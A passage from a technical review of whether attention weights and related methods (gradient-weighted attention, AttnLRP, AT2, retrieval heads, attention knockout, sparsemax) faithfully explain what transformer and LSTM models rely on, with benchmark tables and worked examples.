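| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The size of the gradient, which contains no sign, helped slightly more than knowing the sign did on Yelp and VQA 2.0 and much more on AG News, although Liu and colleagues emphasise the value of the sign. Attention weights apparently fail this test largely because the most attended token often has little effect, and only partly because they can't show the direction of the effect.

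### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Multiplying attention weights by their gradients works well because the gradients reflect the transformed value vector f(x_j), including its length and direction, which a heatmap of the weights leaves out. The gradients that Clark and colleagues computed for BERT's separator token also reflect this vector.

*Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended this product to all layers. For a model in which tokens attend to one another within a single text, the method has four steps.

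1. Choose an output y, such as the logit for "negative", and compute the derivative of y with respect to every attention weight in the model. This takes one backward pass.
2. In each head, multiply every weight by its derivative and set negative products to zero. Average the results over the heads of a layer to get a table Ā.
3. Start with R equal to the identity matrix, in which every position contains only its own token. Going from the first layer to the last, replace R with R + Ā·R.
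4. Read the scores from the row of R for the position that makes the prediction, such as the classification token.

The update in step 3 resembles rollout, but it adds new contributions to the old vector instead of giving each a fixed weight of one half. The derivatives depend on y, so each class gets its own map. An earlier method by the same three researchers uses relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in step 2 instead of attention weights. LRP distributes the output score backwards through the network, using a separate rule for each kind of layer.

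Liu and colleagues tested both on their two transformers. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.136 | 0.150 | 45.4 |
| Rollout | 0.073 | 0.190 | 43.4 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.127 | 0.145 | 28.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with LRP | 0.194 | 0.123 | 26.5 |
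| Chefer and colleagues, generic method | 0.318 | 0.093 | 21.2 |

The generic method, which uses gradients and combines the layers, did best on every measure. Neither step alone explains this result. Using gradients in only the last layer hardly changed comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and combining the layers without gradients, as rollout does, made both worse.

The method's scores are never negative, because step 2 removes the negative products. It does well in the sign test because words that oppose the prediction rarely reach the top of its ranking, but a reader can't tell from the scores whether a word opposes the prediction or is irrelevant to it. The best method in Zhu and colleagues' driving experiment includes the length of the value vector as a factor in the product and averages over noisy copies of the image. The derivative already depends on that length, so the method partly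 counts it twice.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Gradient-weighted attention still treats the attention weights as given, so it misses the effect a word can have by drawing attention away from other words. AttnLRP, introduced in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), includes this effect. It is a version of LRP with special rules for the two steps that make attention non-linear.

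For the sum of weights times values, each product receives relevance in proportion to its share of the sum. Half then goes to the weight and half to the value. The softmax rule passes the weights' relevance on to the scores. With s_j for the score of source j, R(α_j) for the relevance of its weight, and m running over all the sources,

R(s_j) = s_j·[R(α_j) − α_j·Σ_m R(α_m)]

A score is itself a product of a query and a key, so its relevance is again split in half between the two.

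The invented review used earlier with Lopardo and colleagues' formulas shows how these methods differ. Its three words have attention scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Alone, each word would give the review a score of 0, −2 and 1 respectively. The model's score for the whole review is −0.4, so its output is "negative". The table is for that output, so all signs are reversed.

| Word | Attention weight | Attention × gradient | With negatives set to zero | AttnLRP |
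|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| questionable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| fun | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.10 |

Attention ranks "popular" first, and the other three methods rank "questionable" first. AttnLRP gives "popular" a small negative score because more attention to it would leave less for "questionable". (The half of each score's relevance that belongs to the query goes to the classification token, which isn't shown.)

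The softmax rule also has a weakness, because it includes the attention score s_j as a factor. Adding 1 to all three attention scores would change the AttnLRP scores but leave every weight and the output unchanged. "Fun" receives nothing through the softmax here only because its attention score is zero.

Like the generic method, AttnLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tried on LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They tested faithfulness by altering the input and measuring the effect on the output, so their evidence has the same limitations as other deletion tests.

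### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid relying on deletion by using data in which they already know which words matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In another, that token counts only if a second one is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

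They trained BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network, on the original data plus 20 per cent of such examples. Both models labelled new planted examples almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data alone got 50 per cent right. The models trained with planted examples must therefore have used the planted tokens. The table shows the share of these tokens, from 0 to 1, that each method ranked at the top for single sentences from film reviews.

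| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, order | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
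| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(The figures for Integrated Gradients use a mask or unknown-word marker as the blank input, and those for LIME use 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

The first two rows use the same gradients. Each token's gradient is a vector with hundreds of entries. One row uses the vector's length, and the other uses the average of its entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. On BERT, this difference determines whether the method finds nearly all the planted tokens or fewer than half. A benchmark result for "gradients" may therefore depend mainly on how the vector was turned into a single score.

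Gradient length is also nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only half of the tokens when two tokens matter. Gradient × input does far better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word combinations that BERT relies on, but warn that a method's success may not carry over to another model or a more complex shortcut.

These benchmarks didn't test attention. The closest evidence comes from Pruthi and colleagues' experiment on predicting gender, where networks with ordinary training put nearly all their attention on the pronouns. Attention can evidently pick out a decisive word when one exists, at least if nobody has trained the network to keep attention off it.

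Tests in which the important features are known in advance can also expose failures in attention's rivals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assigned random labels to photographs of birds and then altered only the photographs with one label, for example by adding a watermark. Any network that predicts well must use the altered region, so an ideal method would assign all importance to that region. SHAP, the best of the five methods, assigned an average of 69 per cent to altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. Zhou and colleagues also tested attention in text models and reported deficiencies there too.

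### Attention and gradients in larger language models

Basu and Chakraborty compared the two kinds of ranking in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For attention, they averaged the weights over all layers and heads. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, leaving out words that would give away the label. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

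retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

In their example, a model gives the label "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty text, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79.

They repeated the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats, so a useless ranking should score about 50%. The table gives average win rates under deletion for five of the models, with attention first and gradients second. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

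| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |

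Attention has the higher win rate in 18 of these 20 comparisons. It is also ahead on SST-2 for the other two models, Mistral 7B (57.5 against 47.4) and DeepSeek 7B (62.2 against 40.5). This is the opposite of what Bastings and Filippova's argument would suggest. But many of attention's results are close to chance, particularly on SST-2, where it beats random selections 53 per cent of the time in both Llama models.

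Of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, 18 have win rates below 50%, and 14 of those are gradient rankings. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful. For several short reviews, the gradient ranking for Llama 3.1 placed "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous", and it did worse than every random selection. Some of the 18 are hard to distinguish from chance, because the paper's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points either side and only nine of the win rates are below 45%. Eight of those nine are for gradients, so the problem with the gradient rankings is real, although a different way of converting each gradient vector to a number might have given a different result.

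The GPT-2 figures are weak evidence of how these methods perform on a working model, because GPT-2's answers were close to random. In a separate test with the standard prompt, it got 52 per cent right on SST-2, which has two labels, and 31 per cent on e-SNLI, which has three. Rewording the e-SNLI prompt raised the win rate for gradients from 14.7 to 68.6, while accuracy stayed near chance.

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the selected tokens with words that people had marked as evidence. In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03, so they found no evidence that a heatmap is more faithful when it highlights the words a person would choose. They had enough texts to detect a correlation of about 0.14, but a weaker one may exist.

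### An audit of image classifiers

Jia and colleagues tested a modern version of the argument that the model uses its attention weights. They hypothesised that an explanation will be more faithful if it is computed from the parts of the network that carry information to the output. This favours attention rollout for a plain vision transformer and, for convolutional networks, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the final map of image features.

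On the silicon wafer maps, rollout had a deletion area of 0.211 on the vision transformer, less than half of Grad-CAM's 0.432 to 0.525 on three other networks. The networks differed as well as the methods, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that rollout is better than Grad-CAM. But when Jia and colleagues explained all four networks with the masking method RISE, the areas were all close to 0.1, so the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM must come mostly from the methods, or from how well each suits its network.

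RISE also scored higher than every method that reads the network's internals, so reading weights that the network actually used was not enough to get the best score. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their hypothesis as a guide to which method suits which network, not as a guarantee that the method will be the best available.

### Why the rankings conflict

Bastings and Filippova point out that texts with words cut out are unlike the training data, so a drop in probability may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of an important word. Comparing an explanation's selections with random ones helps to separate these two causes. Basu and Chakraborty made this comparison for explanations that select steps in a model's written reasoning. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered common-sense questions, removing almost any steps changed the answer. The selected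 steps therefore had a high comprehensiveness, 0.95, but they beat only 19 per cent of random selections.

Random selections don't remove the problem entirely, because the result still depends on what replaces the missing words. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4 under deletion, against 83.7 for gradients. When Basu and Chakraborty instead replaced the words with tokens from other texts, attention fell to 42.6 and gradients stayed at 83.4. On IMDB, the same change raised attention's win rate from 71.3 to 91.8 for the same model, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review damages the text more than replacing the words does. Changing the method of removal moved five of attention's 28 model and dataset combinations across Basu and Chakraborty's 55 per cent minimum for positive evidence.

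The choice of filler can matter even more. For GPT-2 on 100 sentences from SST-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8 and gradients 52.8 under deletion. When each gap was filled with an unknown-word marker, attention's rate fell to 12.9 and gradients' to 22.0. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs, since the model can't interpret so many markers. Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal in images when they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with at least two methods of removal and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. By that standard, the evidence for attention is strong with Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate is 77.3 under deletion and 77.5 with replacement, but not with Llama 3.2.

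Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. RISE hides parts of an image and records the output, which is almost what the test does when it scores the resulting map. In Liu and colleagues' sign test, leave-one-out scores could never have the wrong sign if they were computed with the same method of removal, because the test would repeat the measurement. A high score for such a method shows that it predicts the effect of deletions well, but is weaker evidence that it describes how the model handles an intact input.

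LIME, which also works by hiding words, lost this advantage on long texts in Basu and Chakraborty's tests on BERT. It retained the most of the prediction on SST-2 (0.617, against 0.398 for attention and 0.394 for gradients), but only 0.182 on the much longer IMDB reviews, where attention retained 0.385 and gradients 0.519. A long text has far more combinations of words to sample, and Bastings and colleagues also found that LIME needed more altered copies for longer texts.

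Redundant features cause a different kind of error in deletion tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features would be enough for the answer, whichever is removed first appears useless. Some benchmarks retrain the model on the reduced data to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained model can do equally well with a different feature from the one the original model used. The removed feature then appears not to matter, even though the original model used it.

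Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a different model from the one people use. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by including masking in the original training. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so researchers can mask tokens in a test without changing the model or giving it an unfamiliar kind of input. Most language models are trained only to predict the next token and have no mask token to represent missing information.

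## Can attention show which part of its prompt a language model used?

People now ask language models questions about long documents, and they often want to know which passage an answer came from. The same question arises with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. Attention seems well suited to this task because it is the model's only way to get information from earlier positions. The task is also coarser than in the classification benchmarks, because it requires finding a passage or sentence rather than a single word.

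### Removal as the ground truth

Most researchers count a passage as used if removing it makes the model's answer less likely. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, adopt this as their definition. Their first measure is a version of comprehensiveness that uses the log-probability of the model's original answer Y and removes the k passages that a method ranks highest:

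top-k drop = log p(Y | full prompt) − log p(Y | prompt without those k passages)

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.06, the drop is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Their second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores, not only the highest. They remove random sets of passages and, each time, add up the scores of those that remain. They then calculate Spearman's correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of Y. Suppose passages A, B and C have scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Keeping A and B gives a sum of 0.9, keeping only A gives 0.7, and keeping B and C gives 0.3. If the probabilities of Y are 0.58, 0.55 and 0.07 respectively, the order matches and the correlation is 1.

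Removing a passage from the prompt tests whether it influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a passage stating that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned this in training, it may give the same answer without the passage, so the passage may score close to zero. They ran four methods that work by changing the prompt, before and after fine-tuning taught the model information in the passages. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two sets of passage rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

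Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. This seems too strong, because the fine-tuned model may depend less on the passages, in which case the lower score is accurate. But their result means that a score near zero is not evidence that a passage is irrelevant.

### Learning which heads to read

Directly measuring how removing parts of a prompt affects the output requires running the model many times for each prompt. ContextCite, a method from 2024, fits a separate linear model to the results of at least 32 random removals. Averaging the attention weights over all layers and heads takes far less computation, but it has been accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

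Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the problem was weighting every head equally. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head attends to the distances that the answer mentions, while others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The researchers' method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each head.

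1. For each head h and each source s (a passage, sentence or token in the prompt), it adds up the attention weights on the tokens of s and averages over the positions i that predict the answer's tokens: A_h(s) = (1/|Y|)·Σ_i Σ_{j in s} α_h(i,j).
2. It scores the source with one coefficient per head: τ(s) = Σ_h θ_h·A_h(s). The coefficients start out equal, which gives the same ranking as averaged attention.
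3. For each of 2,000 training prompts, it runs the model 32 times, removing each source with a probability of one half, and records the probability of the original answer.
4. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of those probabilities.
5. For a new prompt, it applies the learned coefficients to the attention weights, with no removals.

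Suppose one head gives passages A and B total weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads gives A 0.35 and B 0.40, so B ranks first. If the heads are instead multiplied by learned coefficients, 2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and then added, A scores 1.21 and B scores 0.27, so A ranks first.

Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, even when the software hasn't stored the attention weights and must recompute them.

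Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and questions about documents, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also traced the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its earlier steps. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each prompt, even with Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers in a question-answering task with many irrelevant passages.

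The learned coefficients follow no common pattern across models. The large ones are mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in the other two models, so a rule such as "use the last layers" would not suit all three models.

AT2 comes close to meeting Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness because its scores are trained to predict the effects of an intervention, the removal of about half of the sources. Most models are not trained on prompts altered in this way, however, and much of the information about which attention weights matter comes from the removals. AT2's single coefficient for each head can also correct only for the head's typical behaviour, not for one source whose value vector is unusually short or points the opposite way.

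Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. The score adds up separate effects, so it misses interactions between sources. And a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both words, although its answer will contain only one.

### The same setting on different models

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested averaged and learned scores on models that accept text, images, audio and video. Its basic method averages attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers and adds up the weights on each source. A variant learns a coefficient for each head, much like AT2.

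In the document task, the model receives 15 text passages and images from a long document. The researchers blanked out the two sources that a method ranked highest and measured how far the answer's log-probability per token fell. They then subtracted the fall caused by blanking out two random sources. For audio, they silenced the top-ranked 20 per cent of the recording. Higher scores in the table are better.

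| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni, documents | Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | MiniCPM-o 4.5, documents | MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the answer | 0.216 | 0.034 | 0.248 | 0.067 |
| Averaged attention | 0.351 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.136 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.374 | 0.081 | 0.432 | 0.169 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.189 |
| ContextCite | 0.389 | 0.099 | 0.453 | 0.193 |

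On Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged attention achieved 95 per cent of leave-one-out's effect on documents, without the 16 extra runs per question that leave-one-out needs. The same setting achieved only 23 per cent on MiniCPM-o, less than half the effect of ranking sources by their similarity to the answer, which uses nothing from inside the model. Learned coefficients raised the figure to 96 per cent. Only about a fifth of their total size was in the last third of the layers, so the averaged score had left out most of the useful heads. A user could not have discovered this from the attention weights alone.

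Averaged attention also favours long sources, because each extra token adds some weight. On Qwen2.5-Omni's documents, the scores correlated at 0.51 with source length, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. Dividing by length overcorrected (−0.60), while the learned coefficients reduced the correlation to 0.08. About half of those coefficients are negative, so more attention from some heads lowers a source's score. The resulting score predicts the effect of removing a source and is no longer a share of the model's attention.

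The most plausible scores were not the most faithful. Averaged attention ranked a source that people had marked as evidence above one they hadn't 83 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni's documents. Leave-one-out did so 72 per cent of the time, but removing the sources it ranked highest had a larger effect on the answer.

Another option is to ask the model to cite its sources. When Qwen2.5-Omni did this, hiding the sources chosen by attention had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited ones for documents, and 3.1 times for audio. With MiniCPM-o, hiding the cited document sources had a larger effect than hiding those chosen by attention. Neither method is therefore reliable on a model that nobody has tested by hiding sources.

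### Heads that copy from the prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, selected heads by what they attend to while the model copies. They hid a sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in an unrelated text of up to 50,000 tokens, and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. A head counts as retrieving a token if its largest attention weight is on that token in the hidden sentence when the model generates the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over about 600 tests per model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the same procedure for finding these heads.

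Across four model families, 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling them retrieval heads, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, but the correlation between families was below 0.1. A list of one model's retrieval heads will therefore probably work for its fine-tuned versions, but not for a model from another family.

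Wu and colleagues then switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, and every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. One model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but recommended going to the beach, where the hidden sentence had recommended eating a sandwich. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score by up to 23.1 per cent, while switching off random heads made no significant difference. Switching off either kind had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

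These experiments show that the high-scoring heads are important as a group, but not what each one does. A copy suppression head could get a high retrieval score while making the attended word less likely, which is also a problem with the prefix-matching score for induction heads. The retrieval score also counts only exact copying, so it would miss a head that helps the model paraphrase a passage.

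When the models failed with all heads active, where the retrieval heads attended often matched the type of error. If a model copied the wrong passage, these heads were attending to that passage. If it made up an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. This pattern might help users detect made-up answers, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often such a warning would be right.

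### Blocking a link instead of reading it

Averaged attention often predicts which parts of the prompt would change the answer if removed, and attention from well-chosen heads predicts this better. To find out whether a particular transfer of information between two positions mattered, researchers have to block it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) does this with attention knockout, which masks the attention link between the two positions in some layers, just as left-to-right models mask later tokens. If the probability of the answer then falls sharply, the link was important.

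Knockout can test a specific route. Suppose a contract states a fee on page 2 and a later clause refers to it. Removing page 2 shows whether the fee influenced the answer at all. Blocking only the links from the answer to page 2 shows whether the model needed to get the fee directly from that page, because the later clause can still attend to page 2 and pass the fee on.

For the same reason, a knockout that changes nothing doesn't show that the source was irrelevant. Geva and colleagues warn that when they block a link in one layer, the information may already have moved between the positions in an earlier layer. The removals used to train AT2 avoid this problem because they block attention to a source in every head and layer, but they can't show which route the information took. A large effect may come partly from the blocked weight moving to other tokens, as it does when a sink is removed.

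A model may need to attend to a part of the prompt that doesn't state the answer. Geva and colleagues found that when models recall facts from training, the lower layers gather facts about a subject at the position of its name, and attention in later layers then extracts the requested fact from that position. If someone asks for the capital of Zambia, attention to "Zambia" could be essential even though the prompt never mentions Lusaka. A source-tracing tool that highlighted "Zambia" would correctly show that the model used the word, but a user would find no evidence for the answer there.

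### Which reasoning steps mattered?

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared reading attention, blocking it and rerunning the reasoning. The study used 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, written by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half were wrong.

Their reference measure was resampling. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. They kept only the runs from the second set in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. Unlike removal, resampling always leaves the model with reasoning it could have written.

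To measure attention between sentences, the researchers averaged each head's weights for every pair of sentences. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The same heads tended to do this on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between heads' concentration on one half of the problems and their concentration on the other half. Switching off receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than switching off random heads did.

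Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads tended to have a larger effect on later sentences under resampling, but the average Spearman correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The average correlation between these effects and the resampling effects was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

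They consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention aims to measure a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between. A sentence containing a calculation has little importance under resampling if the model would soon do that calculation anyway, even if later sentences use its result directly. Still, a correlation of 0.22 is too low for attention to reliably identify the important steps in a single solution.

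The methods agree better on types of sentence. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored highly on both receiver-head attention and resampling, while calculations scored low on both. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposes converting the number to decimal in sentence 13, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point. Receiver heads mostly highlight sentences that start a calculation or state a key result. Blocking attention links the early decision to recheck "20" with the later explanation of why it was wrong.

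Blocking attention to a sentence also puts the model in a situation unlike its training, which may distort the measured effects. The receiver-head scores depend partly on where a sentence comes in the solution, so some of the correlation of 0.22 may reflect position rather than importance.

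## Can a model be trained so that its attention explains it?

Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to keep attention off the words they relied on. Training might instead make the weights a better guide to what a model uses. Researchers have mainly tried to do this by making the vectors a network attends to less alike or by setting most attention weights to exactly zero.

### Hidden states that point the same way

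Shuffling a recurrent network's attention weights often leaves its output nearly unchanged. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, attribute this partly to hidden states that point in similar directions, because any weighted average of such vectors points that way too. They measure the similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all the hidden states:

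conicity = (1/n)·Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

Suppose a text has two hidden states, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a conicity of 0.995. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted average of (1, 0.08). Swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is only 9 degrees away. If the states were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would turn the average by 77 degrees, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

In ordinary LSTMs trained on 14 datasets, the average conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77. Vectors in random directions had a conicity of 0.02 to 0.30, depending mostly on the length of the text, because n perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of 1/√n.

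High conicity makes it likely, but not certain, that the attention weights don't matter. A classifier that multiplies the second coordinate by 50 and ignores the first would compute 4 from (1, 0.08) and −4 from (1, −0.08), and so make opposite predictions from two nearly parallel vectors. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also had to test how the output responds to changes in the attention weights.

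### Training the states apart

The main remedy in "Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" is to penalise conicity, a measure of how closely the hidden states point the same way. The training loss gains a term λ·conicity, with λ set to 0.5 for most datasets. A stricter version removes the component of each new hidden state that lies along the mean of the earlier ones.

The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the one trained for diversity. The "no context" column is for a network that has attention but processes each word separately. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

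| Task | Accuracy (%), ordinary / diverse | Accuracy (%), no context | Conicity, ordinary / diverse | Correlation with gradients, ordinary / diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 / 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.5 / 88.5 | 88.3 | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 / 91.0 | 87.7 | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| SNLI | 78.2 / 77.0 | 75.4 | 0.56 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
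| QQP | 78.7 / 78.4 | 77.8 | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.58 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 99.1 / 100 | 42.0 | 0.56 / 0.07 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 / 58.2 | 37.4 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.75 |

Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated two of the earlier tests. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, whereas it had made little difference to the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. The penalty nearly guarantees this result, which shows only that the weights matter, not that the largest ones mark the most important states. The second test, Serrano and Smith's, is more informative. It erases hidden states in order of attention, and on several datasets the diverse networks changed their decision after far fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM. Paraphrase detection still needed many erasures, perhaps because the network has to read the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary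 LSTM already changed its answer after few erasures, because it attended to the answer word itself.

The diverse network also put more attention on informative words. For each text, a separately trained network selected a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately. The share of attention on these words rose from 0.35 to 0.62 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.76 on IMDB. Punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens in Yelp reviews, and its share of attention fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent. Human judges preferred the diverse network's heatmaps for 72 per cent of Yelp reviews and 99 per cent of bAbI questions, which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible.

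On film reviews, however, the diverse LSTM was at most slightly more accurate than the network without context. It may have become easier to interpret partly by losing most of the benefit of reading words together. On bAbI, it answered every question correctly, while the network without context answered only 42 per cent correctly, so the diverse LSTM's hidden states must still have contained information from other words. The penalty requires the states to differ from one another but, unlike Jukić and colleagues' penalty, doesn't tie each state to its own word.

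### Weights of exactly zero

A softmax heatmap gives every word some weight, so it never states that a word was left out. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, replaces the softmax with the set of weights closest to the raw scores, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

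α_j = max(0, s_j − τ), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1

For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the sparsemax threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A variant called sparsegen adds a setting λ, always below 1, that controls how many zeros appear. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. With λ at 0.5, the scores in the example double and the weights become 1, 0 and 0.

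In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested whether sparse attention weights make it easier to find the words behind a decision. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on three classification tasks and compared the attention weights with gradients for the hidden states and, separately, for the input words. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ.

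| Network and task | States, softmax | States, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

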